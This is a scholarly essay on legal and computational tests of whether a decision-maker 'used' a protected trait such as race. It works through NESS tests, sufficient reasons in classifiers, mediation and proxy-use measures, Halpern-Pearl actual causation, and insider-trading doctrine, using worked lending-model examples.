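### A fortified test for discrimination law

Bavli wants American courts and legislatures to use a version of NESS in all cases of intentional discrimination. In *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation* (2021), he argues that the but-for test, by definition, clears an employer who discriminated but also had a lawful reason that was enough for the same decision. He says the test also makes discrimination hard to prove, because employment decisions involve many factors and an employer can usually find a lawful reason afterwards, whether or not it was the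 real one.

The rival motivating-factor test requires only that the trait played some part in the decision. Bavli objects that this gives a jury nothing definite to work out. Suppose a racist employer rejects a Black applicant for a driving job, and the applicant has no driver's licence. A jury applying the test could reasonably find for either side. Bavli thinks the test measures the jury's sense of who is responsible rather than cause and effect, and that this is why courts and legislatures restrict what a claimant can win under it.

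Under his replacement, the *fortified NESS test*, a protected trait is a factual cause if it was a but-for cause of the outcome. The trait may also be a factual cause if it was one of several factors that came before the outcome and removing one or more of the others would have made it a but-for cause.

Bavli applies the test to an example from the Supreme Court's decision in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020). A company promotes whoever has more points. Jim, who is 55, has 85 points, and his 35-year-old rival has 90. The company then deducts five points from Jim's score because of his age. He would have lost 85 to 90 even without the deduction, so his age was not a but-for cause. But if he had been as well qualified as his rival, he would have lost the promotion because of the deduction, so his age passes the second part of the test.

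In case 3, the but-for test compares the applicant with someone who has the same low income but a different postcode. The fortified test also compares two applicants without low incomes, one with the suspect postcode and one without it. The lender refuses the first and lends to the second, so the postcode counts as a cause.

Bavli calls this the potential-outcomes framework, which he had earlier used to defend changing several causes together. The comparison is sound, but both applicants in it differ from the real one. It shows that the postcode could have been decisive for someone else, and under the test, this counts as a fact about the original decision.

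One worry is that claimants who would have lost out anyway will receive windfalls. Bavli replies that an employer that discriminates also gets a windfall if it pays nothing because the victim happened to be less qualified. He would let courts adjust the damages.

### Sufficient reasons in a classifier

The NESS test has an exact counterpart in computer science. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) studies classifiers whose features and decisions are all yes-or-no. A *sufficient reason* for a decision is a minimal set of the applicant's feature values that fixes the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any value would mean the rest no longer fix the decision.

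In their example, a college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected features. Bob is male, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but did not pass the exam. The two sufficient reasons for admitting him are good grades plus being male, and good grades plus a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The two sufficient reasons for admitting her are good grades plus passing the exam, and good grades plus a rich hometown.

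Darwiche and Hirth call a decision *biased* if changing only protected features, one or several at once, could reverse it. A *classifier* is biased if it makes at least one biased decision. They prove two results:

- A decision is biased exactly when all of its sufficient reasons contain a protected feature.
- A classifier is biased exactly when at least one sufficient reason for at least one of its decisions contains a protected feature.

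The first result holds because a reason with no protected features would keep the decision the same however those features were changed. If there is no such reason, the unprotected features alone don't settle the decision, so some change to the protected ones will reverse it. Bob's admission is therefore biased and Lisa's is not.

The second result depends on minimality. Lisa's hometown is an indispensable part of one sufficient reason, so hometown must be decisive for some possible applicant with good grades, such as a woman who did not pass the exam. Lisa's admission therefore proves that the classifier is biased, even though the admission itself is unbiased.

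The lending cases are simpler, because every sufficient reason has only one member.

| | Case 1 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses if | P1 = 1 or P2 = 1 | P1 = 1 or L = 1 |
| Protected features | P1 and P2 | P1 |
| Sufficient reasons for this refusal | {P1 = 1} and {P2 = 1} | {P1 = 1} and {L = 1} |
| Reasons with a protected feature | both | one of the two |
| Is the decision biased? | yes | no |
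| Is the classifier biased? | yes | yes |

A decision is biased in this sense if race is a but-for cause of it when the tester changes every carrier of race together. The NESS test requires only that *some* sufficient reason contain a carrier. The two tests agree in case 1 but differ in case 3, where the postcode was a NESS cause of a decision that Darwiche and Hirth would call unbiased. Their terms suit the regulator who objects to the lender's policy even though a particular applicant lost nothing.

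Missing a carrier still leads to the wrong verdict. If the tester in case 1 overlooks the surname, they will mistake {P2 = 1} for a lawful reason and judge the refusal unbiased.

The test also has to find every sufficient reason. Suppose a lender approves existing customers with good repayment records, and new customers from a favoured postcode. An existing customer with a good record and the favoured postcode has two sufficient reasons for approval. One is being an existing customer with a good record. The other is having a good record and the favoured postcode, because anyone with both gets approved whether they are an existing customer or a new one. Darwiche and Hirth use a formula of this form to show that some older algorithms can miss a reason. If the postcode is protected, missing the second reason hides the evidence that the classifier is biased. For other decisions, missing a lawful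 reason would make an unbiased decision look biased.

*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) explains that a decision can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, so listing them all is often impractical. Darwiche and Hirth instead compute one formula that summarises them all. For a classifier already converted into a suitable logical circuit, this takes time proportional to the circuit's size. *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI* (2021) extends the method from testing one decision to describing every biased decision a classifier can make.

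### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

According to *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021), Judea Pearl's account of what causes a particular event also starts from the idea behind NESS. He separately defined two probabilities that measure necessity and sufficiency across a population. Let X = 1 if an applicant has the suspect postcode and Y = 1 if the lender refuses. Y(X←0) is the decision after an intervention that sets X to 0.

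- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y(X←0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y(X←1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a refused applicant with the postcode would have received the loan without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a successful applicant without the postcode would have been refused with it.

Suppose the lender with 450 applicants from the suspect postcode, 400 of whom have low incomes, also has 550 applicants from elsewhere, 200 of whom have low incomes. The lender refuses anyone with the postcode or a low income. It therefore refuses all 450 applicants from the postcode. Removing the postcode would change the decision for only the 50 without low incomes, so PN = 50/450, or about 11%. Of the applicants from elsewhere, 350 receive loans. Giving them the postcode would cause all 350 to be refused,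 so PS = 350/350, or 100%.

The postcode is thus rarely necessary for a refusal but always sufficient for one. A tester who reported only PN would make the lender look almost innocent. But PS describes people who received loans, so a high value cannot show why the lender refused any particular person. In a related test called *denoising*, experimenters copy the value of a component inside a neural network from one run into a contrasting run.

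Probabilities are also useful where nothing guarantees the outcome. Fumerton and Kress imagine a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom decays, which might take a minute or two thousand years. It explodes after five minutes. Planting the bomb was not part of any set of conditions that guaranteed an explosion, so it fails the NESS test, although it was clearly a but-for cause. A lending model that decides partly at random raises the same difficulty, unless the tester counts the model's random numbers among the conditions.

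### Too many causes

The NESS test may count far too many things as causes. In another of Fumerton and Kress's examples, a railway switchman fails to pull a switch and two trains collide. His failure was enough for the collision only because nobody else stepped in. If Bill Gates had been carefully monitoring the switchman, the trains would not have collided, so Gates's absence is as necessary to the sufficient set as the switchman's failure.

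Wright answers that the law needs to consider only wrongful conduct, and Gates did nothing wrong. Fumerton and Kress largely accept this. They add that the test still excludes countless other conditions, and that no one should expect more from a purely factual test.

Mackie instead replies that causal claims are relative to a *causal field*, the range of situations within which we want to know why the result occurred in some and not in others. Whatever holds throughout the field is background and cannot be a cause. If the field in case 3 is everyone who applies, the postcode helps to separate refusals from loans. If the field is applicants with low incomes, the lender refuses them all, so there are no loans for the postcode to separate from refusals. A lender and a regulator may disagree about whether the postcode was a cause because they have different fields in mind.

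The objection also has a purely logical version. Let N be everything that was enough for a fire in someone's basement, and let B be the fact that the owner was wearing a blue shirt. The condition "not B, or N" is not enough for a fire by itself, but together with B it implies N, so the shirt seems to complete a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress avoid this result by excluding sets in which another condition already contains something sufficient as a part. The problem cannot arise for sufficient reasons in a classifier, because they contain only the values of listed features.

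In a large model, however, this test can count every feature as a cause. Suppose an applicant has 20 features worth one point each, and the lender refuses anyone with ten or more points. Every feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set of ten, so each counts as a cause of the refusal, including a single weak proxy for race. The tester can ignore the lawful features, as Wright proposes, but the proxy still counts as a cause, just as it would for an applicant with exactly ten points, who would not have been refused without it.

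The test can also miss a contribution. Suppose a refusal requires one point, a low income adds a full point, and a postcode adds half a point. The income is enough alone, so the postcode belongs to no minimal sufficient set and fails the NESS test, although most people in Macleod's survey called such a reason a cause. A defender could split the income's point in two and combine one half with the postcode. But if testers may split contributions freely, any feature that adds anything to the score becomes a cause. A minimum size for contributions would prevent this, but neither the sufficiency account nor the counterfactual account gives one.

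### The cause that never acted

Cases 4 and 5 are harder for the sufficiency account. They have the same truth table as case 3, and therefore the same sufficient reasons. In case 5, the income component produces the refusal and stops the postcode component from acting. A bare sufficiency test still counts the postcode as a cause, because it would have been enough. In case 4, the test wrongly counts low income as a cause for the same reason. It even counts the postcode of the existing customer with the good record, although the lender had no need to look it up.

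Bavli's fortified test handles this through timing. In one of his examples, a woman asks a man for a job as a delivery driver. He has publicly said that he would never hire a woman, but he is unemployed and has no job to offer. Her sex did not cause the outcome, because the outcome was already settled when he perceived her sex. The same reasoning separates cases 4 and 5 when a clerk checks the files in stages. If the clerk looks at income first and refuses, the refusal is settled before the postcode can contribute to it.

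Timing is less helpful when a model receives every input at once. It also leaves room for argument when people make the decision. Bavli says that the lack of a driver's licence preempts race as a cause, but that Jim's weaker qualifications do not preempt his age, even though the missing licence and the weaker qualifications were each enough to decide the outcome. He concedes that deciding what preempts what can require judgement, and proposes treating an open position and the minimum qualifications as preliminary conditions of a claim. A lender could exploit this by describing its income threshold as a minimum qualification.

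Wright himself replies that the set must actually have operated. Suppose a collapsed bridge delays a boat that a second collapsed bridge, further up the river, would have delayed anyway. The second bridge delays the boat only if the boat reaches it, which never happened, so Wright says the second bridge belonged to no sufficient set of actual conditions. Mackie treats a fatal heart attack that prevents a fatal stroke in the same way, because the heart attack removed something necessary for the stroke. In case 5, the postcode leads to a refusal only if the income component is inactive. That component was active, so the postcode's set was incomplete.

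With this requirement, the verdicts on whether the lender used race are as follows.

| Case | Does every sufficient reason contain a carrier of race? | Does at least one? | Did a set containing a carrier operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes, through the postcode |
| 3 | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | no |

Fumerton and Kress argue that Wright cannot justify the last column. The second bridge blocks the only channel, and the boat is below it. It follows from these actual facts that the boat will not arrive, whether or not it reaches the bridge. The same reasoning applies to case 5. If the income component is inactive, the postcode triggers a refusal, and if the income component is active, the model refuses anyway. The postcode therefore guarantees a refusal without any further condition about the income component.

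To exclude it, Wright needs a narrower kind of sufficiency, in which the set brings about the outcome as well as guaranteeing it. A falling barometer may reliably indicate a storm without causing one. Fumerton and Kress report that Wright told them he had causal sufficiency in mind. But a definition of causation that relies on causal sufficiency is nearly circular. In *Causation (Contribution) and the "No Worse Off" Limitation on Liability*, Wright bases the test on laws of nature and how they apply in a specific situation. This avoids the circularity only if he can tell causal laws from other regularities without already knowing what causes what.

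The circularity is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to explain causation using only laws and logic. It matters less to an auditor who has the lender's model, because the model's equations already specify which component responds to which. In case 5, the auditor can follow the postcode's route to the decision as far as R1, see that R1 is 0, and conclude that the route stopped there. That conclusion depends on the state of a component between the input and the decision, so the auditor could not reach it from the truth table or a list of sufficient reasons.

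## The mediation view: the feature was used if its information travelled to the decision

On the mediation account, the lender used the forbidden information if it travelled through the model and helped produce the decision. The auditor in case 5 who followed the postcode only as far as R1 was reasoning this way. The variables and components along the route are *mediators*, which are things through which one thing affects another.

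This fits the way people explain particular events. As Halpern (2015) observes in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, we point out that her rock hit it and his missed.

But information can reach a decision without affecting it, or have an effect that another route cancels. The account therefore needs a test of whether the information contributed anything. Some proposed tests apply to a model's behaviour across a population, and others to a single decision.

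### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, divides the effect of one variable on another according to the route it takes. Let X = 1 if an applicant belongs to the protected group and 0 otherwise, let Z be the applicant's income, and let Y = 1 if the lender refuses. Y(1) is the decision after an intervention that sets X to 1, and Z(1) is the income the applicant would then have. Y(1, Z(0)) is the decision if X is 1 but the income is what it would have been with X at 0. With E standing for the average over all applicants, the effects are:

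- Total effect: E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]
- Natural direct effect: E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- Natural indirect effect: E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0)]

The direct effect is how much the decision changes when we change race but keep everyone's income the same. The indirect effect is how much it changes when we keep race the same but give everyone the income they would have had if their race had been different.

Suppose a lender's model does receive race. It refuses everyone with a low income, and it also refuses one in ten applicants from the protected group at random. If everyone's race were set to 0, 20% of them would have low incomes. If it were set to 1, 50% would, including the original 20%.

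| Race | Income as it would be with race at | Share refused | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% | (baseline) |
| 1 | 1 | 55% | total: 35 points |
| 1 | 0 | 28% | direct: 8 points |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | indirect: 30 points |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 38 points, but the total effect is only 35. Of the 30% whose income is low only because of their race, the lender would also refuse one in ten at random. Either route is enough for these people, so the sum counts them twice, which adds the extra 3 points.

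Pearl connects the direct effect with discrimination law. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996), an American appeals court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". The lender in the five cases passes this test automatically, because all the information about race reaches its model through mediators.

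The indirect effect is too broad to replace it. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains, the indirect effect mixes routes that people consider fair with routes that they don't. A *path-specific effect* lets a change in race reach the decision only along chosen routes, while every other route carries what it would have carried without the change. An auditor could count the route through postcode and leave out the route through income.

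Redundancy is a problem for this view too. Suppose that race determines both postcode and surname in case 1. For an applicant with neither proxy, switching on either the postcode route or the surname route alone leads to a refusal. But the actual applicant has both proxies, so switching off either route alone changes nothing.

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) gives a way to make the parts add up. The auditor measures the effect along one route while the others are off, then measures the effect along the others with the first on. In case 1, this gives 1 + 0, so the auditor attributes the whole effect to whichever route they chose to switch on first. Nothing in the lender's model determines that choice.

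### Which routes are acceptable

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) label variables, which is less tedious than judging every route separately. They call a variable *resolving* if the trait influences it in a way we accept. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. Someone who considers the choice of department a legitimate explanation would label it as resolving.

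The labels support two attitudes. A sceptic suspects every route from the trait to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. A benevolent observer accepts every route unless it passes through a variable labelled as a proxy. They disagree about unlabelled routes. For example, if a lender's model uses shopping habits that differ between racial groups, only the sceptic objects.

Kilbertus and colleagues call a route through a proxy only *potential* proxy discrimination, because several such routes can cancel. Their criterion for actual proxy discrimination uses an intervention, which they write as "do". A decision R shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for all values p and p′,

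P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

In their linear example, the proxy P affects another feature X with strength β, and the model computes R = λ₁P + λ₂X. Setting P to p contributes (λ₁ + λ₂β)p to the result, so the proxy has no overall effect if λ₁ = −λ₂β. For example, if the postcode raises X by 2 points and the model gives X a weight of 3, a weight of −6 on the postcode cancels the effect. The model cannot make this correction if the postcode is not an input.

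Cases 3 to 5 count as discrimination under this criterion. Of the 1,000 applicants described earlier, 600 have low incomes. Setting everyone's postcode to the suspect value leads to 1,000 refusals, and setting it to another value leads to 600. These results are the same in all three cases, so the criterion, like the but-for test, does not distinguish between them.

Records of past decisions are even less informative. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no criterion based only on the statistical relations among trait, features, outcomes and decisions can determine in general whether the sceptic's objection applies, because two different causal structures can produce exactly the same data.

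### Proxy use inside a program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, say that a program has *proxy use* of a protected trait if one of its intermediate computations is strongly associated with the trait and influences the output.

They illustrate this with several imaginary banks. One uses zip code to infer race and lends to white applicants. Another lends to people from two zip codes, one mostly white and one mostly Black, so its rule has nothing to do with race. A third uses zip codes to sort applicants by race, but disguises this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. The second and third banks' offers are both unrelated to race, but only the third bank's program contains a step that predicts race and affects the offer.

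To measure the *association* between the result U of a step and the trait A, Datta and colleagues use

d(U, A) = 1 − [H(U | A) + H(A | U)] / H(U, A)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is 0 if U and A are independent and 1 if each determines the other. It rises slowly: with two groups of equal size, a yes-or-no step that matches race for 90% of people scores only about 0.36.

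The measure requires the proxy and the trait to predict each other. A full postcode may predict race well, but race doesn't predict a person's full postcode, so the better proxy is the step that checks whether the postcode is one of the mostly Black ones. Datta and colleagues want this restriction because a model's inputs, taken together, can predict almost any trait, so a one-way test would flag most models.

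*Influence* is the probability that one randomly drawn applicant's decision changes when their U is replaced with that of another randomly drawn applicant. A program fails if a single step exceeds chosen thresholds for both association and influence. A person then judges whether that use is acceptable, for example because of business necessity.

Redundancy lowers the influence score. Of the 1,000 applicants, 450 have the suspect postcode. If the lender refused people only for their postcode, the postcode's influence would be 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 49.5%. In case 3, the swap can change the decision only for the 400 people without low incomes. Of these, 50 have the postcode and 350 don't, so the influence is (50 × 0.55 + 350 × 0.45) / 1,000, or 18.5%.

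When several inputs carry the same information, the influence score can fall to zero. Suppose three inputs always agree about an applicant's race, and the lender refuses anyone for whom at least two of them indicate the protected group. Swapping one input never changes a decision, so each has an influence of 0, although the refusals follow race exactly. As with the but-for test, the search has to change the inputs together. Datta and colleagues test one expression at a time, though that expression can be large, and they concede that many separate expressions with weak influence may have a strong influence together.

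*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) solves this for models that add up weighted inputs. It lets a component include any fraction of each input's contribution, measures association by squared correlation, and defines influence as the component's variance divided by the variance of the model's output. If a model spreads its weight evenly over ten identical inputs, each has an influence of only 1%, but together they have 100%. The paper's search can find such a combination efficiently. The fast version sometimes raises false alarms, but if it finds no proxy above the thresholds, there is none.

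### Why the text of the program matters

Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can have four properties that seem reasonable:

- If the trait itself is an influential input, the program uses it.
- Replacing an input with something that predicts it perfectly doesn't remove the use.
- Adding an input that the program ignores makes no difference.
- If the inputs are independent of the trait, the program doesn't use it.

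For example, suppose a program flags applicants whose recorded race differs from the race their postcode indicates. Race is an influential input, so the program uses it. If postcode predicts race perfectly, the programmer can replace the recorded race with a prediction from the postcode. The program then compares a prediction with itself and never flags anyone. The second property implies that the program still uses race, but the last two imply that it doesn't, because it behaves like a program that ignores all its inputs.

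Datta and colleagues therefore let the verdict depend on how the program is written, so their method can separate some cases with the same truth table. If an expression occurs in several places, their search replaces it in every combination of those places. In case 4, R1 both triggers the refusal and switches off RL. Replacing R1 in both places gives an influence of 18.5%, as in case 3. Replacing it only where it triggers the refusal leaves RL as it was, and the influence rises to 40.5%. The postcode in case 5 occurs only once, so its influence stays at 18.5%.

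### Actual causes and witnesses

Leaving the reserve component as it was is also the central idea in the best-known definition of what caused a single event. Halpern and Pearl based it on structural equations and later revised it, and Halpern published the modified version in 2015. Under this version, a set of variables X, with the values they actually had, is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

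- AC1: X had those values and the outcome happened.
- AC2: There is a set W of other variables such that changing X, while keeping W at its actual values, prevents the outcome.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

A variable in W is a *witness*. Holding it at its actual value stops it from compensating for the change in X. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. The earlier versions also allowed variables in W to take values they never had, such as Billy not throwing, and needed a further condition to avoid counting Billy's throw as a cause.

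If X contains several variables, each is *part of a cause*. Halpern notes that what people call a cause is often only such a part. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) follows his suggestion and counts each part as a cause.

In case 1, P1, P2, R1 and R2 are all 1. Setting P1 to 0 makes R1 = 0, but R2 is still 1 and the lender still refuses. No witness helps, because holding R2 at its actual value keeps it active. Setting P2 to 0 fails for the same reason. Setting both P1 and P2 to 0 turns off both components, and the applicant gets the loan. The postcode and the surname are therefore a joint cause, and each is part of it. Halpern gives the same analysis of a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match would each have started.

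In case 4, R1 = 1 and RL = 0. Setting P1 to 0 turns off R1. Normally RL would then become active, but the auditor holds it at its actual value of 0. With both off, the applicant gets the loan, so the postcode is a cause by itself. Low income isn't a cause, because R1 stays active whatever the income is. It can't be part of a joint cause with the postcode either, since the postcode is enough alone and AC3 excludes anything unnecessary.

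In case 5, the postcode played no part in the refusal. RL = 1 and R1 = 0, and setting P1 to 0 changes neither, so the lender still refuses. This remains true if the auditor holds RL or R1 at its actual value. Low income is a cause by itself, with R1 as the witness. If the auditor holds R1 at 0 and sets L to 0, RL becomes 0 and the lender no longer refuses. AC3 again prevents the postcode from being added to this cause.

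The definition lets the auditor choose which variables to hold fixed, and this choice matters. Halpern discusses an earlier proposal by Hitchcock, which tests one route at a time and holds everything off that route fixed. If race determines both postcode and surname in case 1, changing race reverses the refusal. But the change has no effect through either one while the other is held fixed. Under Hitchcock's test, race would then affect the decision without doing so along any route.

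### Degrees of responsibility

Every winning vote counts as a cause of an election's result in the same sense, whether the election is won 11–0 or 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a number to distinguish these cases. A cause has a *degree of responsibility* of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on it. Each winning vote has a responsibility of 1 in the 6–5 election, because no other vote has to change, and 1/6 in the 11–0 election, because five other voters must switch before one vote is decisive.

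Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version of the degree of responsibility that suits the modified definition. The degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest possible total of variables in the cause plus witnesses. In case 1, the joint cause has two members and needs no witness, so the postcode's degree is 1/2. In case 4, the postcode needs one witness, so its degree is also 1/2.

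| Case | Cause among the inputs | Witness | Postcode's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | postcode and surname jointly | none | 1/2 |
| 2 | postcode | R2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | postcode and low income jointly | none | 1/2 |
| 4 | postcode | RL | 1/2 |
| 5 | low income | R1 | 0 |

The degree of responsibility helps with a difficulty for the sufficiency account. When an applicant has 20 features worth one point each and the lender refuses anyone with ten or more points, every feature is a cause under the NESS test. Eleven features must change before the score falls below ten, so each has a responsibility of 1/11. If the applicant had exactly ten points, each feature contributing a point would have a responsibility of 1. An auditor can ignore small values, but would again need a cut-off.

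An auditor who doesn't know the model's internals can average the postcode's degree of responsibility over the possible cases. Chockler and Halpern call this average the *degree of blame*. If cases 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely, the postcode's degree of blame is (1/2 + 1/2 + 0) / 3, or 1/3. They stress that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which matter for moral responsibility.

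### The choice of variables

The verdicts depend on which variables the auditor includes in the causal model. Halpern shows this with the forest fire. If the model contains only the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are a joint cause. Suppose we add a variable for "match but no lightning" and say that the fire starts if there is lightning or if this new variable is 1. The fire still starts in the same circumstances, but now the lightning is a cause by itself and the match isn't part of any cause.

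The same addition turns case 1 into case 2. In case 2, R2 stands for "surname but no active postcode component", the lending version of "match but no lightning". A critic can therefore say that whether the surname contributed depends on how the auditor describes the model.

Halpern thinks the definition should work this way, because someone who includes a variable for the mechanism cares about the mechanism, and the answer should reflect that. For a forest fire, the investigator can choose whether to include such a variable. An auditor with access to a lender's model has less freedom, because they can check whether the model has a component that turns off when the postcode component is active. But a neural network has no single correct list of parts. Researchers can divide it into layers, neurons or combinations of neurons, and a component may act as a backup in one description and not in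 another.

The range of values a variable can take matters too. Dyrkolbotn imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full lethal dose. Under the modified definition, Jane didn't contribute to his death if Julie could have given him nothing, but she is part of a joint cause if Julie's only alternative was to give him half a dose. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options.

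A lender's scoring bands can have the same effect. In the earlier example, the lender refuses anyone who scores one point or more, and a low income adds a full point and the postcode half a point. If the only other income band adds nothing, changing the income alone reverses the refusal, and the postcode is not part of any cause. If that band adds half a point instead, the applicant gets the loan only if both the income and the postcode change, so the postcode becomes part of the cause, even though the lender treated this applicant identically under both schemes. Halpern suggests that degrees of blame can help in such cases, since they average over what might have happened, but the auditor then has to justify the probabilities used in the average.

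### The boulder, the railway switch and the correction

Checking one step at a time can't always establish that information travelled to a decision. The postcode may affect a component, and the component may affect the decision, without the postcode affecting the decision. In a well-known example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive.

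The modified definition gives the right answer, that the boulder isn't a cause of the hiker's survival. Without the boulder, the hiker survives, even if we hold the hiker in a ducking position, so no witness makes survival depend on the boulder. Lewis's chains of dependence do make the boulder a cause. An auditor should therefore test whether the decision depends on the input along the whole route, and not infer this from the individual links.

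A railway example that Halpern takes from Hall is harder. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join again further on, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, the flip is not a cause of its arrival. But the flip is a cause if "on the left track" and "on the right track" are separate variables, because holding "on the left track" at 0 and undoing the flip leaves the train on neither track, so it never arrives.

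Halpern replies that some scenarios are too abnormal to count, such as a train that goes left at the switch without being on the left track. But case 4 has the same structure as the railway. Because the applicant has a low income, RL is active exactly when R1 is inactive, and either one leads to a refusal. To count the postcode as a cause, the auditor has to imagine a reserve component that stays inactive when it should act, which seems just as abnormal as the train scenario. Chockler and Halpern mention a similar worry about Suzy, since her case requires Billy's perfectly accurate throw to miss.

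The equations alone can't justify treating the cases differently, but the purpose of the rule might. With the train, we care only whether it arrives. A rule against using race in any form also covers how the lender reaches its decision, and in case 4 a component that reads race produced the refusal. This supports the verdict that the lender used race.

Tests for proxy discrimination and actual causation can also give different results when a model corrects for bias. Suppose one component of a model adds a point for a favoured postcode, and a second subtracts a point whenever the first adds one. The model lends to anyone whose score is at least 0. An applicant from the favoured postcode scores 1 − 1 = 0 and gets the loan, just as they would with any other postcode. Under the criterion of Kilbertus and colleagues, there is no proxy discrimination. But if the auditor holds the correction at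 −1 and removes the bonus, the score falls to −1 and the applicant is refused, so the postcode is an actual cause of the loan.

Halpern discusses a story with the same structure, in which an assassin poisons a drink only because a bodyguard has already added an antidote. He accepts that the definition alone gives an unintuitive answer and again appeals to abnormality. In lending, though, neither answer is plainly wrong. The information travelled through the model, but its overall effect was zero. Whether the model used the feature depends on whether the rule concerns the path the information took or its overall effect.

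### Finding the causes of a network's prediction

Applying the definition also takes a lot of computation. For each variable outside the proposed cause, the auditor must decide whether to hold it fixed or let it respond, so the number of combinations doubles with every variable. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single value is a cause is *NP-complete*. No known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case, although a proposed witness is quick to check.

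Alechina and colleagues show that the search for causes takes only polynomial time if the equations and the outcome contain no negations. This result covers cases 1 and 3 but not the others, whose equations contain a negation.

In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (August 2026) make the search practical for small problems. They assume that every input is a yes-or-no variable and that the user already has a correct causal model of how the inputs affect one another. Their algorithm calculates limits on the network's output for a whole group of witness combinations at once. If the limits show that the prediction always changes or never changes, the algorithm stops checking that group. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again. They prove that it finds every actual cause, along with the smallest set of witnesses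 for each.

In their example, a bank's network gives an applicant a risk score of 0.66, where 0.5 or more counts as high risk. The applicant has high expenses and negative cash flow. Changing the expenses alone makes the applicant low risk. Changing the cash flow alone doesn't, because under the causal model this applicant would then have unsecured exposure. If unsecured exposure is held at its actual value, changing the cash flow also makes the applicant low risk. High expenses and negative cash flow are therefore separate causes, and a but-for test would have missed the cash flow.

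On randomly generated problems, the algorithm finished every run with up to 28 inputs within the three-minute limit, while checking every combination worked only up to 20 inputs. A third of the algorithm's runs timed out at 30 inputs, and all of them did at 34. Network size made little difference. More than two thirds of the completed runs had several causes, so an auditor who stopped at the first would often have missed others.

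Strobel and colleagues also tested a network that selects US households receiving food aid for checks on benefit errors. Their analysis took a median of 4.6 seconds per household. When they ignored the relations among the inputs, the median number of causes rose from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the causes they found were spurious according to their causal model. That figure is only as reliable as the model, which they built from the programme's regulations.

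More basically, the method cannot hold RL or R1 fixed in the five lending cases, because its witnesses are inputs and it treats the network as a single function from inputs to output. If postcode and income don't affect each other, it will report them as a joint cause in cases 3, 4 and 5 alike. To separate these cases, the auditor has to intervene on components inside the network, including any backup heads in a language model. There may be far more than 28 of these components.

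Someone who claims that a lender used the postcode only needs to name one witness, hold it fixed and run the model once to show that the decision changes. A lender who denies it has to rule out every possible witness, or prove something about the model's structure that makes checking them all unnecessary.

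## The possession view: having the information is enough to count as using it

On the possession account, people who have forbidden information when they decide count as having used it, whatever other reasons they had. This avoids the need to rule out every way the information might have affected the decision, which is hard even when an auditor can inspect a model's components and harder still with a human decision-maker.

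The main legal model is insider trading. American law forbids people to trade shares "on the basis of" important information that is not public, if the trade breaches a duty of trust. But a company director who has such information may also be selling shares to pay for a house, and an investor who receives an illegal tip may also have done their own research. *Mixed Motives Insider Trading* (Verstein, 2021) describes a three-way split among federal appeals courts over people who trade for both lawful and unlawful reasons.

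### *Teicher* and the idle secret

The Second Circuit's *United States v. Teicher* (1993) was the first decision to discuss the problem at length. A lawyer in New York had been leaking his firm's takeover plans, and the investment manager Victor Teicher and the analyst Ross Frankel traded in the target companies. Frankel claimed to have other reasons, including research and a published rumour. The trial judge told the jury that it was enough that the two men traded while knowingly possessing the leaked information, and that the government did not have to prove they traded because of it.

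On appeal, the defendants objected that this instruction would convict someone who merely went ahead with a trade planned before the tip arrived. The appeals judges still favoured the "knowing possession" standard because they thought it was simple, it fitted insiders' existing duty to disclose what they know or abstain from trading, and actual use was difficult to prove. They also wrote that information, unlike a loaded weapon that may stand ready but unused, "can not lay idle in the human brain". A trader who knows a secret may alter a planned trade, or stick to a plan that public news would otherwise have led them to drop.

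This is still an argument about causes. The effects the judges listed would count as influence in Lewis's sense, but they are easy to miss if one asks only whether the person would have traded anyway. The argument therefore supports treating possession as very good evidence of use, which is a weaker claim than that possession *is* use.

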